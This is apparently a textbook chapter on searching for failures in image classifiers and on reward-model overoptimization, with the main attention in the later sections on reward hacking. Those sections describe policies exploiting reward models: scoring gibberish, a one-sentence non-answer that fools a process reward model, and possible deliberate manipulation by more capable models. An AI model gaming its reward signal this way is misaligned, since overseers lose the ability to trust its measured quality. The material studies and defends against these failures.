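A small rotation changes most of the pixels in a photograph but hardly ever changes what it shows, so the tester can keep the original label. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their size in each direction. In their most thorough search, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

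| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| All 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the gradient search did no better than a single random try, and on all three datasets it did worse than ten random tries. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks. A gradient search tends to climb the nearest peak and stop there. Madan and colleagues had the same problem with rendered scenes.

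Some errors could have come from parts of the object leaving the frame. To check, the researchers added black borders wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame and trained new networks on the bordered images. The full search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. An MNIST network trained against small pixel changes classified only 1.2% of images correctly under the full search, far fewer than the ordinary network.

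Recolouring an image preserves its correct label only for some tasks. A blue frog is still a frog, but a program that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones needs the colour. The colour attack of Hosseini and Poovendran begins by changing only the hue and allows larger changes in colour strength with each try, so it usually finds mild changes first. It reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10. The first try succeeded on more than 14% of images.

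### Searching a generator's code

Song and colleagues wanted new pictures, so they searched the output of a generator. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a generator g(z, y), which turns a label y and a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture of y. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. The same training also produces a classifier, c, which the attack uses as a check.
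2. Fix the label y, choose a wrong label t, and draw a random starting code z⁰.
3. Adjust z until the target classifier labels the picture t.
4. Show the picture to five people, and count it as a success if most of them see y.

Step 3 minimises a loss with three terms, where f_t and c_y are the probabilities that the target gives to t and the checking classifier gives to y:

loss = −log f_t(g(z, y)) + λ₁ × [average over i of max(|z_i − z⁰_i| − r, 0)] − λ₂ × log c_y(g(z, y))

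The first term rewards pictures that the target mislabels. The second penalises any number in the code that moves more than r from its starting value. Without this penalty, the search might produce the same picture every time. The third term rewards pictures that the checking classifier still recognises as y, on the assumption that the two classifiers make different mistakes. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

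Besides the two digit classifiers with guarantees, Song and colleagues attacked three networks trained to resist small changes. One classified handwritten digits, one classified house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and one sorted celebrity portraits into male and female. People gave the intended label to 85.2%, 84.2% and 91.1% of the generated pictures, respectively. Norm-bounded attacks on the same networks had succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time.

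The norm-bounded figures are shares of all attempts. The researchers, however, showed people only pictures that the target had already mislabelled, so their own figures measure how often the generator produced what they asked for. Of the two classifiers with guarantees, the one with the stronger guarantee even had the higher "success rate". These results prove that failures exist and that the search can produce hundreds of them, but they cannot be used to rank classifiers by robustness.

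The failures were also fairly specific to the target, since five other digit classifiers still got between 77% and 95% of the confirmed pictures right. When people were shown a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated one 77% of the time. They picked out digits with altered pixels 93% of the time when the changes were large enough to fool the same classifier equally often.

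### What diffusion models changed

Diffusion models draw everyday objects far more convincingly than early GANs did, and many of them accept a written description. A diffusion model starts from random noise. A network estimates what picture lies under the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two repeat this for perhaps 200 steps. An attacker can intervene at every step:

direction of the step = u + w × (p − u) + s × a

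In this formula, u is the direction the network outputs without a text prompt, p is the direction it outputs with one, and a is the direction that increases the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label. A value of w above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect, and s sets the strength of the attack.

According to *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), this simple method often produces just an ordinary picture with small, hidden pixel changes. The diffusion model moves the image towards natural pictures while the classifier's gradient moves it towards the wrong label, and a natural picture with tiny changes usually meets both aims. The paper's attack averages the classifier's output over transformed copies of the picture, such as rotated or cropped ones, because hidden pixel changes seldom fool the classifier after such transformations. It also gives a 20% weight to a second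 prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger".

The resulting pictures transfer better to other models. Those made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-H, a much larger network of a different design, 45% of the time, compared with 30% for the simple recipe. Ordinary pixel changes made against ResNet-50 did not change ViT-H's error rate, which is about 11% on clean photographs.

But a burger with a banana in it has two fair labels, so a classifier that labels it "banana" has not clearly failed. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a successful attack. They acknowledge that visible defects inflated the success rate for one set of attacks, in which they chose the wrong labels at random.

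*VENOM* (2025) presents an attack that can work from a text prompt alone, and describes a trade-off between success and image quality in earlier diffusion attacks. A study by Fazlija and colleagues also suggests this trade-off. They ran six attacks on 2,966 clear ImageNet photographs, against a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes. People then rated the altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs averaged between 0.6 and 1.0.

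| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 |
| Hue and saturation shift | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 |

People found the pictures most convincing when they came from the two attacks that fooled the network least often. Of the six attacks, NCF was the most obvious to people but got the best automatic score, which combined eight measures of image quality.

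### InSUR, an attack that starts from an instruction

Another diffusion attack, InSUR, needs no photograph at all. As Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, the user types an instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". The program then works like this:

1. It removes noise in the ordinary way up to a chosen point, then splits the process into an ordinary run and an attacked run.
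2. At each step of the attacked run, it jumps ahead in a few large strides to a rough version of the finished picture, and shows that version to a classifier whose gradients it can compute.
3. It adjusts the noisy picture to make the classifier's answer worse, and takes the next normal step.
4. If the two runs drift further apart than a set Euclidean distance, it pulls the attacked run back.

Step 2 matters because a change that misleads a classifier early in generation may have no effect on the finished picture. In one experiment, jumping ahead raised the success rate from 43.3% to 60.1%. Step 4 is the semantic constraint. It reintroduces a norm limit, but around a picture the generator has just made.

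Hu and colleagues also use the ordinary run as a control. They score an attack only when the classifier labels the ordinary picture correctly, and report how often it then mislabels the attacked picture. Across six classifiers, including ResNet-50, whose gradients the attack had used, this rate averaged 62.0% on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, compared with 47.4% for the best rival method. Some of those labels, such as tiger shark and great white shark, are so similar that confusing them is a minor error. When only answers outside a broader category counted, the rate fell to 47.9%, compared with 34.9% for the best rival, *VENOM*.

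For the 3D version, they replaced the picture generator with one that produces whole objects, and rendered each object from random camera positions during the search. They attacked ResNet-50 and then tested it on videos of the objects turning, where it recognised 2.8% of them. However, it recognised only 21.5% of the objects generated without an attack, so most of the failures would have happened anyway. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of the objects that ResNet-50 had recognised. In another test, the researchers moved attacked objects to a different renderer with new lighting and materials, and accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%.

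They also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by asking whether a picture showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. Pictures made to fool a small model fooled LLaVA-1.5-7B in 22% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 35%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 pictures, and both vision-language models are small by current standards.

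*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 18 papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers and ten that use them against vision-language models. Some of these attacks use gradients to steer the diffusion model, as InSUR does. Others need no gradients, because another program plans the picture and the diffusion model only draws it. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that diffusion-based attacks have yet to match other methods against the leading closed models.

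### Finding failures among existing photographs

A tester can also search without making anything. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs that people had already taken and kept the ones that fooled a classifier. The result, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of ImageNet's categories. For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

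1. They downloaded 81,413 pictures that users of iNaturalist, a nature website, had labelled as dragonflies.
2. They removed every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks got right in any of ten crops, or to which either gave the correct label more than 15% probability. This left 8,925.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion to make the errors more varied, which left 1,452.
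4. They picked 80 clear pictures by hand, and say they could have picked hundreds more.

DenseNet-121, which the researchers had not used to select the images, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual photographs of the same categories, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The ImageNet-A images therefore transferred between networks much better than the generated digits of Song and colleagues, probably because many networks rely on the same misleading clues. For example, classifiers tended to label an image as a hummingbird if it contained a hummingbird feeder. One classifier labeled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames of a video.

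The researchers had thrown out the easy photographs, so the 2% does not estimate how often the network fails on new photographs. They could also choose only from photographs people had uploaded, which might not include a rare but dangerous scene. But every picture shows something that really happened, and its label usually comes from someone who was there.

### When the generator draws the wrong thing

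A generated picture has no such witness. The tester takes the prompt or the chosen label as the correct answer, and the generator sometimes draws something else, as with the 1s that looked like 7s. If g is the generator's error rate, e is the classifier's error rate on correctly drawn pictures, and q is the share of badly drawn pictures that the test flags:

share of flagged pictures that are generator errors = q × g / [q × g + (1 − g) × e]

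If 2% of the pictures show the wrong class, the classifier mislabels 1% of the rest and q is 1, about two-thirds of the flagged pictures are the generator's errors. Setting q to 1 assumes that the classifier never gives the intended label to a picture of the wrong class. If it did so half the time, the share would fall to about half, but the test would miss real mistakes by the classifier. For example, if the generator drew a 7 instead of a 1 and the classifier answered "1", the test would record that answer as correct.

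As before, the share rises as the classifier improves. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study by Riccio and Tonella in which generated inputs that caused failures were also more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

The calculation applies to pictures made at random. A search can give worse results, because an easy way to make a classifier output "7" is to turn a 1 into a 7. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured this problem with 364 human assessors. For each task, they made 100 starting pictures and kept those that the classifier labelled as intended. A search then repeatedly mixed and altered the latent codes until the classifier's label changed. Two people assessed each result, and the table shows their verdicts for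 a diffusion model and the smaller of two step sizes.

| Task | Pictures the classifier got wrong | Both people saw a valid picture | Confirmed to show the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 71 | 70 | 65 (92%) |
| Teddy bear (ImageNet) | 86 | 79 | 39 (45%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 47 | 29 (37%) |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 (23%) |
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 (14%) |

With steps ten times as large, the search for house numbers changed the classifier's answer on all 95 starting pictures, but people confirmed only four of the results. The classifier had labelled all 95 as intended before the search, so the search probably made most of them invalid. Some of the unconfirmed pictures may have been real failures, because Maryam and colleagues left out any picture on which the two people disagreed about validity. The gap between pizza and teddy bears appeared with the same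 classifier and the same kind of generator, so a tester cannot assume that the error rate measured on one class holds for another.

The figures for InSUR allow a similar check. The six classifiers got 15.1% of the attacked pictures right, and the attack succeeded on 62.0% of the pictures they had recognised in ordinary form, so it failed on 38%. If all six were about equally accurate on the ordinary pictures, they recognised at most about 40% of them (0.151 / 0.38). A tester who counted every wrong answer would report a success rate of 85%, but most of those errors would be on pictures that the classifiers had also got wrong without an attack.

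The paired control removes such cases, but it does not guarantee that the attacked picture still shows the right thing. Hu and colleagues note that if a search sends gradients back through the whole generator, it is hard to tell whether the result fools the classifier or the generator. A second classifier, like the one Song and colleagues include in their loss, can reject some bad pictures, but a search can find pictures that fool both classifiers. For now, the dependable check is still having people look at the flagged pictures.

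### What a failed search leaves open

Song and colleagues point out that a perfect generator could produce every legitimate picture of every class. A tester could then, in principle, find all of a classifier's errors by trying every code. Real generators fall well short of this. A GAN may learn only some of the variety in its training pictures, and a diffusion model asked for an object tends to draw it against much the same background each time. To vary the background, Hu and colleagues weakened the prompt's influence near the edges of the picture, which raised their success rate from 48% to 52% under a tight distance limit.

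Most generators also cannot control individual pixels precisely enough to reproduce every small norm-bounded change, so Song and colleagues added adjustable noise to the generator's output.

Some evidence suggests that generated failures differ from natural ones. Collins and colleagues measured how far their generated pictures were from ImageNet-A, using a standard statistical distance between sets of images (lower means more alike). When they attacked ResNet-50 and picked a wrong label similar to the true one, their pictures scored 95.9, compared with 94.7 for a set of ordinary photographs. When they chose the wrong label at random, the distance fell to 77.3, but the pictures looked worse.

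A search can also miss failures that its generator can produce. In one test by Maryam and colleagues, a GAN search with small steps started from 99 handwritten digits and changed the classifier's answer on only eight, of which people confirmed five. With steps ten times as large, the same generator and the same number of rounds produced 96 misclassified digits, of which people confirmed 42. A tester who had tried only the small steps might have called the classifier robust.

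## Searching by optimizing against learned classifiers and reward models

In the searches described so far, a tester was looking for failures. Developers run a similar search whenever they train a chatbot against a reward model. They are trying to improve the chatbot, but the training favours any answer that the reward model scores too highly.

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, R, and its training fits the scores to this formula:

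probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(a) − R(b)]))

A reward model turns a score into a probability with the same function as the classifier of 3s and 7s, so it is a kind of classifier. Like most classifiers, it is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

### The policy as the attacker

Researchers call the model in training the policy. The parts of an attack on an image classifier correspond to the parts of this training as follows:

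| Attack on an image classifier | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| The classifier | The reward model |
| The attacker | The policy |
| An input | A prompt together with the policy's answer |
| The correct label | How good people would judge the answer to be on reflection |
| A failure | A high score for an answer that people would judge to be poor |
| The perturbation budget | None, unless the developer penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point |

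The words "on reflection" are needed because people's quick verdicts can be wrong too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it.

The same thing happens with pictures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image generator that draws a two-headed dog after too much optimization for particular features. Presumably the second head raises the picture's score for looking like a dog. This generator's developer wanted a good picture of a dog, unlike the testers who deliberately steered diffusion models towards a classifier's errors.

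That difference in aims is a weak point in the comparison. An attacker looks for answers that are both bad and highly scored, but a policy earns nothing for being bad, and good answers raise its score as well. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer is then:

average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

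Here V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, every extra point of score brings half a point of quality and half a point of error, so the answers still get better. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently in answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

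### How quality rises and then falls

Overoptimization means raising a learned score so far that true quality falls. Measuring it required far more human judgments than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large one. Then they optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its outputs.

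They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For both methods, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] over the answers y that the optimized policy gives

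Here π(y) is the probability that the optimized policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives it. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Writing d for the square root of the divergence (about 1.35 in this case), Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted true quality well:

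best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R(d) is now the average true quality of the answers, measured in standard deviations and set to zero for the starting policy. α reflects how much optimization improves the answers, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

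Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β), where quality is α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where quality is β × d. One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum quality of best-of-n sampling, but that is the distance at which quality peaks. The paper shows its fitted values only in graphs, so the following table uses invented values, with α = 0.6 throughout.

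| n | Divergence | d | Quality if β = 0.2 | Quality if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

With β = 0.2, quality peaks at about n = 25 samples, and 16 samples give almost all of the gain. By 60,000 samples, the chosen answers are worse than the starting policy's ordinary ones. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about n = 22,000.

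The paper also gives results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The small reward model scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the large model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. For this riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the large model rated it slightly above the sponge.

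Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n sampling using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the original paper, β falls smoothly as the reward model grows, so a larger reward model suffers less from overoptimization. More training data also helps. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report this correctly, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, write that overoptimization worsens with a larger reward model and more data. The size of the policy had little effect in the original experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

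Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality.

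Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people in their experiment, so the results leave out any gap between what people approve of and what they really want. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, posting as leogao, says this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. Training on real human feedback may therefore go worse than the curves indicate.

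### Whether any imperfect score is safe to maximize

If quality eventually falls for every reward model in the experiment, it is natural to ask whether some imperfect score could be safe to raise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this question an exact form. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the imperfect one, called the proxy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

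J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), though the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. It may give two choices the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

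Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the robot must choose from a finite list of policies. A language model is closer to the first case, since its probabilities can vary continuously, though no network can represent every possible policy.

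Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and others. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By a similar standard, best-of-n sampling with β = 0.2 in the table above would count as hacking only once n reached about 22,000, where quality falls below zero, although quality starts to fall when n is about 25.

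World models, which are learned simulators, can have the same flaw when a program uses them to plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful unexploitable world model exists, although the same restriction does give that guarantee for reward functions.

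The paper does find a guarantee for errors above a chosen size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the size of error that the developer can tolerate, and let δ be the largest difference between the real and the predicted probabilities of what happens next, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The model and reality can never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if the planner looks ahead no further than:

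H = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so a world model a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead. The bound covers the worst case, and a particular model may be safe for much longer.

### A search that ended in gibberish

These definitions show that errors exist, but not how large they are in a real reward model. Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A language model wrote answers, and a fixed substitution replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with another, which turned readable answers into gibberish before the reward model scored them. They trained the language model with reinforcement learning to raise its scores, giving it only the scores as feedback. They then collected eight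 answers to each of 100 new prompts.

| Answers | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Attacker after training | +43.78 | 100% |

For example, one prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's output, which was repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If the scores follow the preference formula above, the average gap of 26 points corresponds to predicted odds of more than 100 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

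The random baseline shows that the reward model does not give high scores to all text unlike its training data. Length alone can't explain the high scores either, because the random texts were 2,048 tokens long, the maximum for the attacker. High-scoring gibberish must be rare among all gibberish. The attacker needed training to find it, since the attacker scored low before training even with the substitution.

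The baseline does not rule out the possibility that the reward model gives high scores to repetitive text in general. Randomly chosen tokens rarely repeat, whereas the successful attacks were full of repeats. A second control, with a few random tokens repeated many times, would help show whether the attacker had found something more specific. One clue comes from a version of the attack with a different substitution, which averaged +33.64. When the researchers cut its answers short, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7. Adding the last 256 raised the score to above +30, so the reward model was not simply adding points for each repeat.

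The result also held for another reward model, built on a different language model. The two versions of the attack averaged scores of +14.81 and +16.86, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

This search also avoids the labelling problem that affected the generated digits, because anyone can tell without a panel that the text is not a story about a dog.

### Reward models that check reasoning

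A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of judging only the whole answer. Developers use it to train models to reason, mostly in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They used a standard training method and did not try to provoke failures.

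With a reward model called Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

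With a second reward model, Qwen, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

Another test, by Tiwari and colleagues, gave almost the opposite impression. They used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of incorrect solutions, then tried the tokens on eight new problems.

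| Reward model | Average score without the tokens | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

A tester who ran only this attack would have called Qwen the most robust of the three. Qwen gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so extra tokens cannot offset a bad step elsewhere. But this rule also gives a high score to a solution that never attempts a difficult step, and ordinary training soon produced such solutions.

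### How close ordinary training comes to an attack

The gibberish experiment removed two obstacles that ordinary training would face. A chatbot starts out writing readable text, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy happens to write, so the chatbot would almost never write a long stretch of suitable gibberish for the reward model to score. The substitution solved this problem by turning the attacker's readable answers into gibberish from the start.

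Zhang and colleagues also trained with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Developers often include one by maximizing:

average score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the policy considers always writing one particular piece of gibberish that scores 26 points more than a good answer. The penalty cancels the gain if the divergence is above 2,600, or about 1.3 for each of 2,048 tokens. To stay below that, the starting policy would have to give each token a probability of about 28% on average. Gibberish in mixed languages would normally fall far short of this, though repeated fragments might not, since language models are good at predicting repetition. Even a small penalty would therefore probably make most such gibberish unprofitable.

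*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing a policy trained to attack a reward model with one simply trained for three times as long as was best for quality. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one answer and people preferred the other.

| Reward model | Success of ordinary over-training | Success of the trained attacker |
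|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

A crude attack that only swapped words for synonyms succeeded about as often as over-training, at 13–20%. In a separate experiment that used a larger reward model's score as the measure of true quality, over-training succeeded 8% of the time, and only 1% when the answer also had to be among the worst 5%. Most of the over-trained policy's answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

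Other accounts of ordinary training describe similar faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists long answers, formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. Lambert's course slides on training from human feedback also list confident-sounding padding and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well. This repetition looks like a mild form of the gibberish.

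The gibberish result is therefore good evidence of how badly a reward model can fail, but poor evidence of where ordinary training will lead. In the process reward model experiment, though, ordinary training also ended in complete failure. Two features of that experiment probably contributed. The problems were so hard for a small model that it had little chance of raising its score by solving them, and the highest-scoring bad answer was a short, ordinary sentence that the policy could easily find by chance. A developer can check for both conditions before training.

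More capable policies may also manipulate a reward model deliberately, as an attacker would. Gao and colleagues did not expect this of 2022 models, and they warn that their formulas may stop working for models that can do it.

### Remedies

The drift penalty works like a perturbation budget because it limits how far the policy may move, whether the move is good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve true quality at any given divergence and affected quality in the same way as stopping early. The team was less sure of this result than of the others because it depended on the training settings, according to a reply on the team's behalf below leogao's online summary. Coste and colleagues found that preventing overoptimization of a single reward model required a λ of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

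They got better results from an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score every answer. They trained five copies on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They then rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four copies score an answer at 5 and the fifth scores it at −2, the lowest-score rule gives −2, while a plain average gives 3.6. The researchers also made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

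With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to any overoptimization up to n = 12,500, and final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but prevented it completely only when combined with a drift penalty. A penalty weight (λ) of 0.01 was enough, one-twentieth of the weight required with a single reward model, and it lowered quality almost not at all.

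An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. Disagreement among members is also not always informative. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for answers designed to attack a reward model (−0.70). This makes disagreement more useful for finding attacks than for penalising ordinary answers.

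Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If they do this k times, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an improvement of β × d × ln k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. Research surveyed by Wang and colleagues also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

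A method by Huang and colleagues needs fewer resources. It updates a small part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations, and it raised the policy's win rate on a standard chat test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But it uses no new human judgments. It treats the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest as the better and worse examples, so it may reinforce a mistake when the highest-scoring answer is bad.

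Adversarial training deals with the errors more directly. Amodei and others suggested in 2016 that developers search for answers on which a reward model and people disagree, and Bukharin and colleagues put a version of this into practice with Adv-RM. It works in four steps:

1. Train an attacking policy to earn high scores from the target reward model and low scores from a second one.
2. Keep the answers that the target rates above the starting policy's average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
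3. Pair about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, mark the ordinary answer in each pair as better, and add the pairs to the human comparisons.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, then attack it again.

No person has to label the new pairs, which saves money, but the method relies on the second reward model being right. The attacks exposed a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

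After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that developers can time the end of training less precisely. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar.

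The attack stopped working, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. The Go programs also learned to withstand the adversaries they had trained against, and then lost to new ones. Adv-RM's attacker writes ordinary language, so it would hardly ever produce the kind of text that the later gibberish attack searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such gibberish to a reward model's training data but leave the experiment to future work.

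## Judging finds and reporting results

When a test allows any input, one valid failure proves that the system can fail. The tester has to show that the threat model allowed the input and that the output was unacceptable, but doesn't need to show how common such inputs are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which can be valuable without any measurement.

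A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defender has to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks cannot show that. Random testing can bound the failure rate, but only for inputs from the same source. If n random inputs produce no failures, the failure rate for that source is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests put it below about 0.1%. An adversary's attempts are not a random sample, so a failed search gives no such bound. The tester can report only which search failed and how extensive it was.

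### What a success rate measures

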